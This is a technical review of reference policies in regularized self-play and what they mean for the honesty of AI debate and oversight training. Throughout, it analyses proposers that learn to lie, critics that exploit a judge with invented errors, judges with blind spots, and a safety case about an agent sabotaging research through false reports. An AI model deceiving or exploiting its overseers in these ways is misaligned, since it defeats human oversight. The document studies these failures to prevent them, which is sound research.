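If every equilibrium is honest and the initial reference has full support, a moving reference ends at honest answers wherever it starts, as it did with the table of judge's votes. The initial reference then affects only the path to those answers, but the policy can become less honest before it becomes more honest.

A small change to the game with the careless critic shows how. Suppose a dishonest answer now loses 0.1 when the critic is careful. In every equilibrium, the proposer is always honest and the critic is careless at most 9 percent of the time. With the same starting reference as before and α = 0.2, dishonesty first rises from 10 percent to about 21 percent over two stages. It falls back below 10 percent by the fifth stage and is below 1 percent after ten.

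How dishonesty changes again depends on the starting critic. If the critic is careless under 9 percent of the time in ρ0, lies lose on average from the first stage onward, and dishonesty falls throughout. A developer who stopped training after two or three stages would get a more honest model from this second start than from the first, although both eventually lead to complete honesty.

The central inequality limits how bad the intermediate policies can be. Suppose that always answering honestly and always critiquing carefully form an equilibrium z*, as they do in both versions of the game. Let h be the current probability of an honest answer and c that of a careful critique. Since z* puts all its probability on these two actions, the divergence from it is

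KL(z*||π) = −log h − log c = −log(h × c).

The inequality implies that this divergence never rises from one stage to the next, so the product h × c never falls. Honesty alone may fall if the critic becomes more careful at the same time. In the original game, h × c starts at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and rises to 0.58, 0.65 and 0.67 over the first three stages, while h falls from 0.90 to 0.68.

Because c is at most 1, honesty never drops below the initial product. In this example the product is 45 percent, which is a weak guarantee for a proposer that starts 90 percent honest. If the reference were 99 percent honest and 95 percent careful, honesty would never drop below 94 percent. The bound can't be improved in general, because the proposer's final honesty in the original game approaches 45 percent as α grows.

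A true answer can be worded in many ways. If every mixture of honest wordings forms an equilibrium with careful critiques, the same guarantee holds when h is the total probability of all honest answers and c is the total probability of all careful critiques. The guarantee doesn't require any particular wording to survive.

The guarantee depends on which critic belongs to the equilibrium. In the original table of judge's votes, the equilibrium pairs true answers with a critic that attacks everything, and the initial reference in the earlier example gives that critic a probability of only 5 percent. The initial product is 0.9 × 0.05, so the inequality guarantees only that true answers stay above 4.5 percent. True answers became more common in every stage, but the inequality alone does not establish this.

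The guarantee is also weaker in games with several moves. Perolat and colleagues prove a corresponding inequality for these games, using the version of the penalty that divides by the probability of reaching a position. If the honest equilibrium uses one action at each position, the product in the inequality has a factor for every position that a player could reach while following its own equilibrium strategy. With 100 positions and an initial probability of 99 percent for the honest action at each, the product starts at 37 percent. The inequality allows honesty to fall a lot at one position if the other factors make up for it.

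### Actions that the initial reference excludes

If ρ0 gives an action zero probability, its probability stays at zero in every later stage, as it did for tails in the earlier example where both references always showed heads. This is because the formula for π_K multiplies ρ0(a) by an exponential, which is finite when payoffs are finite, so the product is still zero.

In principle this is the most durable form of honesty, because moving the reference can't undo it. The same limit applies to useful actions, so if the initial critic never made a certain kind of careful check, training could not introduce it.

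Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, and a moving reference can eventually make a very rare text common. Suppose a lie has a probability of one in a billion in ρ0 and an advantage of 0.1 over the truth. At α = 0.2, a fixed reference would raise its probability to about 1.6 in a billion. With a moving reference, the lie would become more likely than the truth after 42 stages. In real training the model might never sample such a lie, though it could still learn it from rewards for similar text. A low initial probability therefore gives some protection in practice, but the theory, which assumes exact stages, puts no limit on how much of that protection training can remove.

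### Drift when payoffs are noisy

The calculations so far assume exact payoffs. Training on sampled debates leaves some error at the end of each stage, and that error has different effects under the two kinds of reference.

Suppose the critic is already careful, so that honest and dishonest answers earn the same payoff. If chance makes dishonest answers look slightly better in one stage, their odds rise. A fixed reference then pulls the policy back toward ρ0. With a moving reference, the new odds become the reference, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy toward ρ0. The true payoffs don't correct the error either, because they are equal.

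These errors add up like the steps of a random walk. Suppose the proposer starts 10 percent dishonest and each stage adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to its log odds. After 100 stages, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √100 = 3, so the range within one standard deviation is 0.6 to 69 percent dishonest. If all 100 stages used the fixed reference instead, the final policy would contain only the last stage's error, and the same range would be 8 to 13 percent.

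Exploitability would not reveal this drift, because every mixture of honest and dishonest answers is an equilibrium. Leal found that overly large updates caused a similar problem even without sampling noise. In one game whose equilibria range from never using a safe action to always using it, the runs ended at low exploitability, with a median of 0.0007, but the final probability of the safe action had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across runs. A smaller step size removed this variation.

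Annealing retains some pull toward ρ0, but the policy ends near the equilibrium closest to ρ0 only if the step size falls faster than α, as in matching pennies.

Drift toward honesty can also cause problems. When the proposer almost never lies, the critic gets almost no reward for checking carefully, so it can drift too. If it becomes careless, the proposer can benefit from lying again, and the moving reference retains what the proposer gains before the critic recovers. Irving and colleagues worried about this kind of instability when they proposed debate.

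## Moving references in language-model training

Unlike DeepNash, which started from random weights, a language model starts with much that is worth keeping and could be lost when its reference is replaced. Researchers have trained language models with both fixed and moving references. In some of this work, two copies of a model compete for a judge's approval. In the rest, a single model solves problems that a program can check. Neither setting is debate, because neither includes a critic, but both test the effect of replacing the reference on real language models.

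### Competing for a preference model's vote

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with a reward model, which scores each reply so that higher-scoring replies win more human comparisons. One score per reply can't represent preferences that run in a circle. In an example from *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024), reply b beats reply a in 90 percent of comparisons, c beats b in 90 percent, and a beats c in 80 percent, so any ranking of the three gets at least one comparison wrong.

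*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two replies and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Two policies play a game in which each writes a reply, and each policy's payoff is the estimated probability that its reply is preferred. The payoffs sum to one, so a policy in equilibrium with itself wins at least half of all comparisons against any other policy. In the three-reply example, that policy gives a and c with probability 4/11 each and b with probability 3/11.

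If we count a whole reply as one move, each player moves once per prompt. The simpler theorems for one-move games then apply, at least when payoffs are exact and policies can assign any probability to any reply. The game is also symmetric, so a single model can play both sides.

Munos and colleagues add a penalty for distance from the initial model, in the same form as R-NaD's transformed reward. They do this because the preference model is more accurate on replies like those it learned from, and because developers may need to keep the model near a "known safe policy". An honest reference would serve the second purpose.

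### Keeping the initial model

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, keeps the initial model ρ0 as the reference throughout. Its update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1−ηα} × ρ0(y)^{ηα} × exp( η w(y) ),

where w(y) is the probability that reply y beats the opponent's reply. The first two factors form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the initial model. If the initial model is honest 90 percent of the time and the current policy 50 percent, then with α = 0.2 and η = 0.5 the mixture is honest about 55 percent of the time.

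Nash-MD also uses this mixture as the opponent, whereas ordinary self-play would use π_t. The initial model thus influences training through both the penalty and the replies the policy has to beat.

Munos and colleagues prove that, if the step size shrinks on a set schedule, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium is at most 8/(α²(T+1)) after T updates. At α = 0.2, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 20,000 updates. It doesn't depend on how rare a reply is under ρ0, which is useful when nearly every possible text is extremely rare.

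Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version on summarizing online posts, using PaLM 2, a large language model, to compare the summaries. In this version, a separate mixing weight sets how much of the initial model goes into the opponent. With a weight of 0.125, PaLM 2 preferred the trained model's summaries to those from pure self-play 59 percent of the time, and to those from a model trained only against the initial model 84 percent of the time. The researchers did not tune each method separately and do not claim that the experiment shows which method is best.

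*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) also keeps the initial model as the reference but uses a different opponent. EGPO first makes a trial update against the current policy. It then returns to the current policy and makes the real update from there, using the formula above with w(y) measured against the trial policy. This counteracts the overshooting that makes self-play cycle.

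With exact payoffs, EGPO's distance from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηα per update. Noise in the payoffs leaves some error but doesn't slow convergence. However, the theorem requires very small steps, because η can be at most roughly one over twice the number of possible replies.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that EGPO can come within any chosen distance of an exact Nash equilibrium, but only with a uniform reference and a very small α. A uniform distribution over texts gives gibberish the same probability as an honest answer, so this guarantee doesn't help a developer who wants to keep an honest reference.

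The language-model experiment trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts from a safety dataset. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the initial model about 77 percent of the time, while Nash-MD's two best beat it between 53 and 56 percent of the time. The preference model that supplied the training signal also judged these comparisons.

### Replacing it to reach the exact equilibrium

COMAL, proposed by Liu and colleagues, is the outer loop of R-NaD applied to the preference game. They prove that it converges to an exact Nash equilibrium if every stage is solved exactly and some equilibrium has the same support as the initial model. The second condition is unnecessary, by the direct argument given earlier for games in which each player moves once. The initial model still limits the outcome, because COMAL is restricted to replies that have nonzero probability under that model.

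Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on the three-reply game, where it reached the equilibrium. Ordinary mirror descent diverged, and INPO, which keeps its reference fixed, converged to a different point.

They then trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes over a set of 64,000 instructions. COMAL and a weakly penalized version of INPO shared the same run for the first two passes. At the start of the third, COMAL replaced its reference and switched to smaller updates. INPO's win rates began to fall after five passes, while COMAL's improved until the sixth. COMAL's best checkpoint beat that of the weakly penalized INPO only 51.3 percent of the time, and it beat a more strongly penalized INPO 55.2 percent of the time. COMAL changed its update size along with its reference, so the reference may not explain the whole difference. They again used the same preference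 model for both training and evaluation.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to reach the exact equilibrium in theory, with the MMD update inside each stage. Its algorithm, MPO, replaces the reference after a fixed number of updates. The paper's analysis also covers stages solved only approximately.

MPO's convergence proof requires the opponent to keep learning during each stage. To save memory, the practical version instead stores one old copy of the model and uses it as both the reference and the opponent until the next replacement. The policy therefore spends each stage learning to beat a frozen opponent. If the stage runs to the end, the result is the mirror-descent step that spiraled outward in matching pennies.

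The table gives the KL divergence from equilibrium in the three-reply game, calculated for α = 0.2 and Liu and colleagues' starting policy of 20 percent a, 50 percent b and 30 percent c.

| Solved stages | Fixed reference | Moving reference, opponent keeps learning | Moving reference, opponent frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.243 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.435 |
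| 3 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.565 |

In practice, MPO stops each stage early, which makes each step smaller and slows any outward spiral. Wang and colleagues' main experiments also last only three or four rounds, probably too few for cycling to show. But these experiments provide little evidence that the practical algorithm would end at an exact equilibrium if it ran much longer.

Moving the reference helped over those few rounds. In one test, keeping it fixed throughout training gave clearly worse results than replacing it. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, MPO beat Nash-MD 51 to 54 percent of the time, although Nash-MD did slightly better against the initial model. EGPO, which keeps its reference fixed, beat MPO by a similarly small margin. As in the large board and card games, the choice of update seems to matter at least as much as whether the reference moves.

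### Using both references at once

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the outer loop for stability without giving up the initial model. In each stage of their method, the policy maximizes

win rate − α KL(π||ρ0) − α′ KL(π||π_k),

where π_k is the policy at the end of the previous stage, and the opponent has matching penalties. The reference π_k moves after every stage, while ρ0 never does. Together the two penalties act like a single penalty of strength α + α′ toward a geometric mixture of the two references.

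As the policy settles, the α′ penalty vanishes, because the policy and π_k become the same. The α penalty remains, so the method converges to the regularized equilibrium around ρ0. Although the method resembles COMAL, it does not reach an exact Nash equilibrium, which Tiapkin and colleagues say is deliberate.

In the earlier game where lying always earned an extra 0.1, a moving reference at α = 0.2 reduced honest answers from 99 percent to 0.45 percent in 20 stages. Adding a permanent penalty of α = 0.2 toward ρ0 would stop the decline at 98.4 percent, however large α′ is and however many stages follow. But the policy would remain exploitable, just as it would with ρ0 as the only reference.

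Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for policies defined by adjustable parameters, which resemble neural networks more closely than lists of probabilities do. Their conditions hold for some simple policies but are not guaranteed to hold for a language model. The theory also implies slow progress when α′ is much larger than α. When α′ is ten times α, the bound on the distance from the regularized equilibrium halves about every 14 stages.

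The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the stages with a moving average of the model's weights, so the second reference follows the policy gradually. Tiapkin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model this way and had a larger model, not used in training, compare the results. Nash Prox beat Online IPO, a self-play method with only the fixed reference, 56 percent of the time. So a moving reference can improve training even when the initial one stays in place.

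The following table summarizes how the five algorithms treat the initial model.

| Algorithm | Initial model as reference | Opponent | Equilibrium that the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Kept | Mixture of current policy and initial model | Regularized |
| EGPO | Kept | Trial policy | Regularized; nearly exact only with a uniform reference |
| COMAL | Replaced after each stage | Current policy | Exact |
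| MPO | Replaced after a fixed number of updates | Frozen copy, in the practical version | Exact, if the opponent also learns |
| Nash Prox | Kept, with a second reference that moves | Current policy | Regularized |

### Resetting the reference in reasoning training

Language models often learn to reason without an opponent. A program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs its code against test cases, and the model earns a reward for passing. Training doesn't cycle here as it does in matching pennies, so there must be another reason to move the reference.

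*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a training run in which the reference moved. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. For each prompt the model wrote a group of replies, usually 16, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. A penalty kept the model near the reference. Its weight was only 0.0001, but the researchers found that it could still come to dominate as the model moved away, so that each update changed the model less. They therefore sometimes replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates.

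They call this a hard reset and usually do it when the model's scores on held-out problems plateau or fall sharply, rather than on a fixed schedule. In the first of eight successive runs, training eventually became unstable and scores fell. For the second, the researchers reset the reference but kept the same data and settings, and the model continued to improve. They reset the reference twice more, in the sixth and seventh runs, when they also doubled the number of replies per prompt. The final model scored about 15 points higher than the starting model in mathematics, 14 points higher in coding and 55 points higher in logic puzzles.

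It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the resets. The second run comes closest to isolating their effect, but it also cleared the optimizer's state when it moved the reference. Later runs also changed the data, the rewards or the maximum output length.

The theory suggests that resetting the reference here mainly weakens the penalty. Because the reward for a given reply never changes, K solved stages at strength α give the same policy as one stage with the initial reference at strength α/K, as in the earlier game where lying always earned the higher reward. In practice, each stage stops before it is solved, so a well-timed reset may still do better than starting with a low α, which would lose the penalty's stabilizing effect too early.

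This equivalence implies that when the reward is right-or-wrong, the odds of correct replies relative to one another stay as they were in ρ0, no matter how many resets take place, because all correct replies get the same reward. If the initial model reached the right answer by method A three times as often as by method B, the final model should too. In practice, though, training tends to narrow the range of replies. The NVIDIA researchers call this narrowing entropy collapse and treat it as a main obstacle to long training.

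*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty for this problem, called CoKL. It keeps the initial model as a frozen reference but compares the trained model with it only on replies that a checker has verified as correct. Suppose the initial model uses method A 30 percent of the time and method B 10 percent, both correctly, and is wrong the other 60 percent. If training removes the errors and leaves the model at 75 percent A and 25 percent B, an ordinary KL penalty is 0.92. CoKL is zero because A is still three times as common as B, but it would be positive if the model abandoned B.

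A similar penalty could in principle preserve an initial model's honest answers while letting training change its mistaken ones. But applying it requires knowing which answers are correct, and developers turn to debate because they can't check that directly.

### How far models drift and what they lose

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) bounds how far a model trained with its algorithm can drift from the initial model. Before update t, the KL divergence from the initial model is at most r_max(t − 1)/λ, where r_max is the largest possible reward and λ is a regularization parameter. The bound grows with every update, so it offers little protection over a long run. A model can also become much less honest without moving far, since going from 99 percent honest to 50 percent on a yes-or-no question takes a KL divergence of only 1.6.

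In their safety experiment, Wang and colleagues used MPO to train a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. A separate model scored the harm in its replies after each round, with lower scores meaning safer replies.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | HH-Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| After round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| After round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
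| After round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |

The model became safer in every round. This fits the previous section's account, in which whatever the judge rewards accumulates over stages, since this judge evidently favored harmless replies. The initial model was the least safe of the four, so a strong pull toward it would have been a disadvantage. An honest reference is the opposite case, because the initial model has a virtue that the judge may not reward.

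General abilities changed much less. Wang and colleagues also ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B with a broad mixture of prompts. The average over six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0. The score on one of them, a test of reasoning about long stories, fell from 42.3 to 40.9. This could be slight forgetting, but a change of that size could also be noise.

None of these results measures honesty separately. A harmless reply can be false, and a program that checks a final answer doesn't check whether the explanation is truthful. Win rates are even less informative, since a false reply that convinces the judge counts as a win.

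The fixed reference may also protect honesty less in current practice than the theory suggests. Liu and colleagues' settings for INPO imply an α of about 0.0007 in the weakly penalized version and 0.003 in the other. At 0.003, if a false reply wins 10 percentage points more often than a true one, fully solving a stage would multiply the odds of the false reply over the true one by more than a trillion. Training ends long before that, so these models may stay near their starting point more because training is short than because of the penalty. If so, a moving reference would make less difference to honesty in a brief run than in a long one.

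### From preference games to debate

Some of this evidence should carry over to oversight games. Small language models can go through several replacements of the reference without collapsing, and a new reference can restart stalled progress. The frozen-opponent problem would carry over too, so a developer who replaces the reference in debate training has to let both debaters keep learning within each stage, or the loop loses its guarantee of convergence.

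The judge is a preference model that compares two finished replies and stays fixed throughout training, so if it can't detect a certain lie at the start, it can't at the end either. When it is indifferent between the true and false versions of a reply, both earn the same reward against every opponent, so exact training keeps their odds the same as in ρ0, even with a moving reference. When it slightly prefers the false version, that version keeps its advantage, and a moving reference compounds it.

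In debate, the judge also hears from a critic, who can learn to expose a lie that worked at first. This gives some hope that debate will produce better answers, but it also means that lying can have a temporary advantage, which a moving reference can make permanent. Preference games have no critic who improves in this way. Circular preferences can also make a reply's advantage temporary, since its win rate depends on what the opponent currently writes, but none of the experiments follows a true and a false reply through such a change.

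Preference games also have only one role. In debate, a single model may be both proposer and critic, so replacing its reference changes the starting point for both roles. Preference training has no counterpart to the honest critic, which is the more vulnerable of the two roles in the earlier table of judge's votes.

A direct test would start two training runs from the same honest model, with the same judge, update rule and number of updates, and replace the reference in only one run. The problems would need known answers, hidden from the judge, so that the researchers could measure truthfulness after every replacement. They would also have to score the critic's honesty separately, because the final answers can be accurate even when the critic attacks everything.

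## Are the exact equilibria of oversight games honest?

Replacing the reference policy lets self-play reach an exact Nash equilibrium, but in an oversight game this helps only if the equilibrium is honest. The judge and the rules of the game determine which policies are equilibria, so changing the reference cannot add an honest equilibrium to a game that has none.

### The argument that optimal play is honest

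Irving and colleagues support their hope for honest equilibria with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions it can solve within that time. If one player may give it evidence to check, it can answer questions in the larger class NP. If two opposing players take turns, the number of turns may also grow polynomially, and both play optimally, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

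One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). The judge can't count them all but can test a single number. Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false too, so Bob names a half with a false figure and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits the range contains one number, which the judge tests. If Alice told the truth from the start, Bob has no winning reply.

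The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the judge suits the problem and never makes a mistake, whereas human judges tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judge quality, debate is limited mainly by the debaters' ability, but they don't know whether people are above it. The second assumption is optimal play, which in the example requires an honest Alice to know the exact number of primes in every range that Bob might pick.

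Irving and colleagues also tested honesty against near-optimal lying, in a game with images of handwritten digits. Two players see the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, sees only the pixels they reveal. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing three pixels each. The judge identified the digit in 59.4 percent of images from six random pixels. The honest player won the debate on 88.9 percent of images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4 percent without that rule.

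A search algorithm with full access to the judge chose the moves, so the results approximate optimal play. So on the other 11 percent of images, some lie beats the truth, and better training would only make players more likely to find it. Many of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest player could not point to the blank space where part of an 8 should have been. If so, the rules of the game made lying optimal on these images, and changing the training algorithm would not fix that.

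### When the judge cannot settle the argument

For every equilibrium to be honest, lies must have rebuttals, and honest arguments must survive the rebuttals that a dishonest player can invent.

If every argument, sound or not, has a reply that convinces this judge, whoever speaks last wins. True and false answers then get the same reward, so both appear in equilibria, and no scoring rule based only on the judge's verdicts can separate them. If instead sound arguments always lead to a point that nobody can convincingly rebut, and the debate is long enough to reach it, the true answer wins and only honest answers remain in equilibrium.

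Real questions probably include both kinds. If the truth wins on 80 percent of questions and the last speaker wins on the rest, a model that lied about everything would lose most of its debates. But a model that can recognize the other 20 percent can lie on those alone without lowering its win rate. Evidence that honesty wins more debates on average is therefore only weak evidence that it wins on the questions the judge finds hardest, which are the ones where people most need help.

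The initial reference matters most on such questions. If lying never gains an advantage during exact training, the odds of true versus false answers stay the same as under ρ0. A moving reference makes any temporary advantage permanent.

The rules of the game also affect whether the critic is honest. In Irving and colleagues' version, each player chooses what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. They stress that neither player is forced to lie. In the proposer–critic version used in recent experiments, there is no reason to expect both players to be honest in every equilibrium. The table of the judge's votes showed that the critic gains by attacking a correct answer if groundless attacks succeed, and has no positive reason to be honest even if they fail.

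### Guarantees for players with limited computation

The PSPACE theorem allows both players unlimited computation. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, is more realistic because an honest player needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if the opponent uses exponentially many.

Debate is zero-sum, so a guarantee for one honest strategy bounds the outcome of every equilibrium. Suppose an honest player defending a true claim wins with probability at least 0.6 against any opponent. The value of the game on that claim is then at least 0.6 for the defender. All equilibria have the same value, so the verifier accepts the claim at least 60 percent of the time in each of them. Suppose also that an honest critic can keep the verifier from accepting any false claim more than 40 percent of the time. A proposer who can choose between a true claim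 and a false one then does strictly better with the true one, so the answer is truthful in every equilibrium of this game.

The same reasoning does not show that the arguments are truthful. A player who wins 60 percent of the time with misleading arguments is just as much in equilibrium as one who wins as often with sound arguments. The guarantee also requires a task that breaks down into steps a person can judge, and an honest player who can carry out those steps.

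This last requirement causes trouble when a dishonest player chooses the steps. That player can split a claim so that one part is false but nobody can efficiently find which. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. For instance, a player could break a simple arithmetic claim into subclaims about whether certain huge numbers are prime. The honest opponent knows that something is wrong but can't point to it.

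Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to address this. As Guan and Hou summarize it, a prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until an oracle, such as a human judge, can check the result directly. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, and doesn't have to find the hidden flaw.

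The protocol guarantees the prover a positive expected reward if its claims are correct and it splits them well. It guarantees a negative expected reward if the claims are incorrect and the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events it assigns a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time. So a prover facing a well-calibrated estimator should prefer to make correct claims.

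These guarantees require three conditions. The claim must have a proof that can be split into pieces the oracle can check within a limited number of levels. The estimator must play a best response to the prover's policy. And the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim.

The stability condition excludes many ordinary arguments. Suppose a claim is true only if 100 independent subclaims are all true. If the estimator gives each subclaim 99.9 percent, the main claim gets 90 percent, but if it gives each 99 percent, the main claim gets 37 percent. We can hardly expect an estimator to distinguish these cases, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an honest prover whose only argument for a true claim has this form.

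Guan and Hou tried to train language models of one to eight billion parameters to play such a game, using questions about long passages. They trained the estimator on verdicts from larger models and the prover by reinforcement learning. The two players' rewards were not exact opposites, so the convergence theorems for zero-sum games don't apply to this version. The prover also had a KL penalty toward its starting model.

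Neither player learned much. The prover's divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate after training, the estimator put nearly every subclaim at about 50 percent. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives of an equilibrium do not automatically lead gradient-based training to it, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But the prover barely moved, so it did not reach any equilibrium, dishonest or otherwise. The experiment used small models, short debates and noisy verdicts, which Guan and Hou list as limitations, so it mostly shows that learning failed.

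### From an equilibrium to an argument for safety

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what else must be true before a developer could rely on debate. It considers an AI agent that might sabotage its research inside an AI company, for example by reporting false results. The argument for trusting the agent has four steps: training has made it good at debate, this skill implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest once deployed, and its work can tolerate some errors.

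The second step is about equilibria, but a trained agent will only be close to one. How close it is limits how often it can lie. Suppose that, against the equilibrium critic, a false answer earns the proposer at least 0.1 less than a true one. A proposer that lies on a fraction f of questions then earns at least 0.1 × f less than its equilibrium payoff, so the exploitability is at least 0.1 × f. If the exploitability is 0.01, the proposer can lie on at most 10 percent of questions. If a false answer earns at least 0.5 less, the limit is 2 percent.

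The more strongly the judge prefers the truth, the less exact the equilibrium has to be to keep lying rare. When the judge prefers the truth only slightly, the exploitability that a fixed reference leaves behind may allow a lot of lying, which is the best reason for wanting exact convergence in oversight. If the judge is indifferent, the bound does not limit lying even at zero exploitability.

Developers would also need to know the exploitability, and training an opponent to beat the agent gives them only a lower bound. The agent could fail to try a behavior that would have earned more, either because that behavior started with a tiny probability or because the agent deliberately avoided behavior that training would reinforce. The sketch's first step therefore depends on exploration guarantees, or evidence that training tries enough of the possible behaviors. The convergence theorems avoid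 this problem by assuming full support and exact payoffs, but neither assumption ensures that a language model will ever sample the right argument.

For the third step, the sketch proposes to continue debate training while the agent is in use, so that training can correct it on new kinds of questions. With a moving reference, this adds more stages, which make lies even rarer if truthful answers earn a higher reward. But if the judge has a blind spot, the added stages compound the advantage of lying for as long as the agent is in use. A fixed reference would limit the damage. Continued training can therefore preserve honesty only when the second step already holds.

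### Debate training at Google DeepMind

The best evidence about where debate training leads comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose proposer and critic argued over mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The researchers kept the judge frozen and used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not to train the models.

They compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge read the proposer's solution without a critic. In the other, a program rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer, which gives a rough upper limit. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one and 77.3 percent with the true answers. Adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

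The difference of two percentage points is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Their averages come from three runs without a critic and four runs with a critic, and only one run used the true answers.

The results after the peak matter more, because developers who have no true answers can't tell when to stop training and need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue too long. Without a critic, accuracy fell as the proposer learned to exploit the judge, whose verdicts became steadily less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

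Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling. They matched each version of the proposer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and vice versa. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40 percent of training and the critic for the first quarter. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. This suggests that play settled, but doesn't show that it reached an equilibrium. The comparisons covered only nearby versions, so they could have missed a slow cycle. The researchers also didn't train a fresh opponent to measure exploitability, and they used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate to keep training stable.

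Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default produces a critic that exploits the judge, unless the rules restrain it. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held up. They explain in a post about the work that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, whereas the proposer has to withstand any critique that might follow. A short limit reduces this advantage but also keeps the critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

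A word limit changes the game and therefore its equilibria. The limit seems to matter more for honesty than anything about the optimizer, since accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without one.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Without a critic, the proposer now exploited the judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. With that extra turn, the proposer reached nearly the same accuracy under the weakened judge as it had under the ordinary judge with a single critique. This agrees with Irving and colleagues' idea that more turns let a judge handle harder questions, though the judge's reliability still declined.

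### Instructions that the reward overrode

Kenton and colleagues also varied how the players behaved at the start, which bears directly on whether an honest beginning lasts.

Early in training, the critic with the "Honest Broker" prompt often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to look for steps the proposer had skipped, which is useful, but also to object to trivial ambiguities in the problem. A critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

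The critic could probably have done better. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train it to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. They suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may change its verdict too rarely. So a critic that can tell whether a solution is right gains little by reporting this truthfully to this judge.

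The researchers also tried the opposite instruction, telling the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as usual, as the proposer eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems. This happened without a critic as well, so the judge alone was good enough at first that correct answers received more reward. Without a critic, however, the proposer later exploited the judge.

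In a further test with the weakened judge, both players were instructed to be dishonest. The critic was told to make the judge reach the wrong verdict. The proposer's accuracy again recovered, to roughly the same peak as in ordinary debate, because its dishonesty lost votes and training removed it. The critic kept inventing errors, which won votes because the judge kept believing them.

These results can't be read as a test of an honest reference policy, because a starting prompt by itself puts no penalty on moving away from the behavior it first produced. The prompt stayed in place throughout training, and the model learned to disregard it. A KL penalty toward the starting model could have discouraged this. Such a penalty normally compares the trained model with the reference on the same prompt, so under the Honest Broker prompt it would have pulled the critic toward conceding when a solution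 was correct. Kenton and colleagues describe their training algorithm only as proprietary and do not mention a KL penalty. If they used none, the experiment shows that an honest start is not enough, and if they used one, it was too weak to keep the critic honest.

Researchers who study debate training sometimes separate its initialization from its dynamics. The initialization is the model's starting weights and its prompts. The dynamics come from the order of turns, what each player sees, and how the judge turns a debate into rewards. On this view, the dynamics determine which equilibria exist. The initialization affects which one training reaches, but it may stop mattering if training runs long enough.

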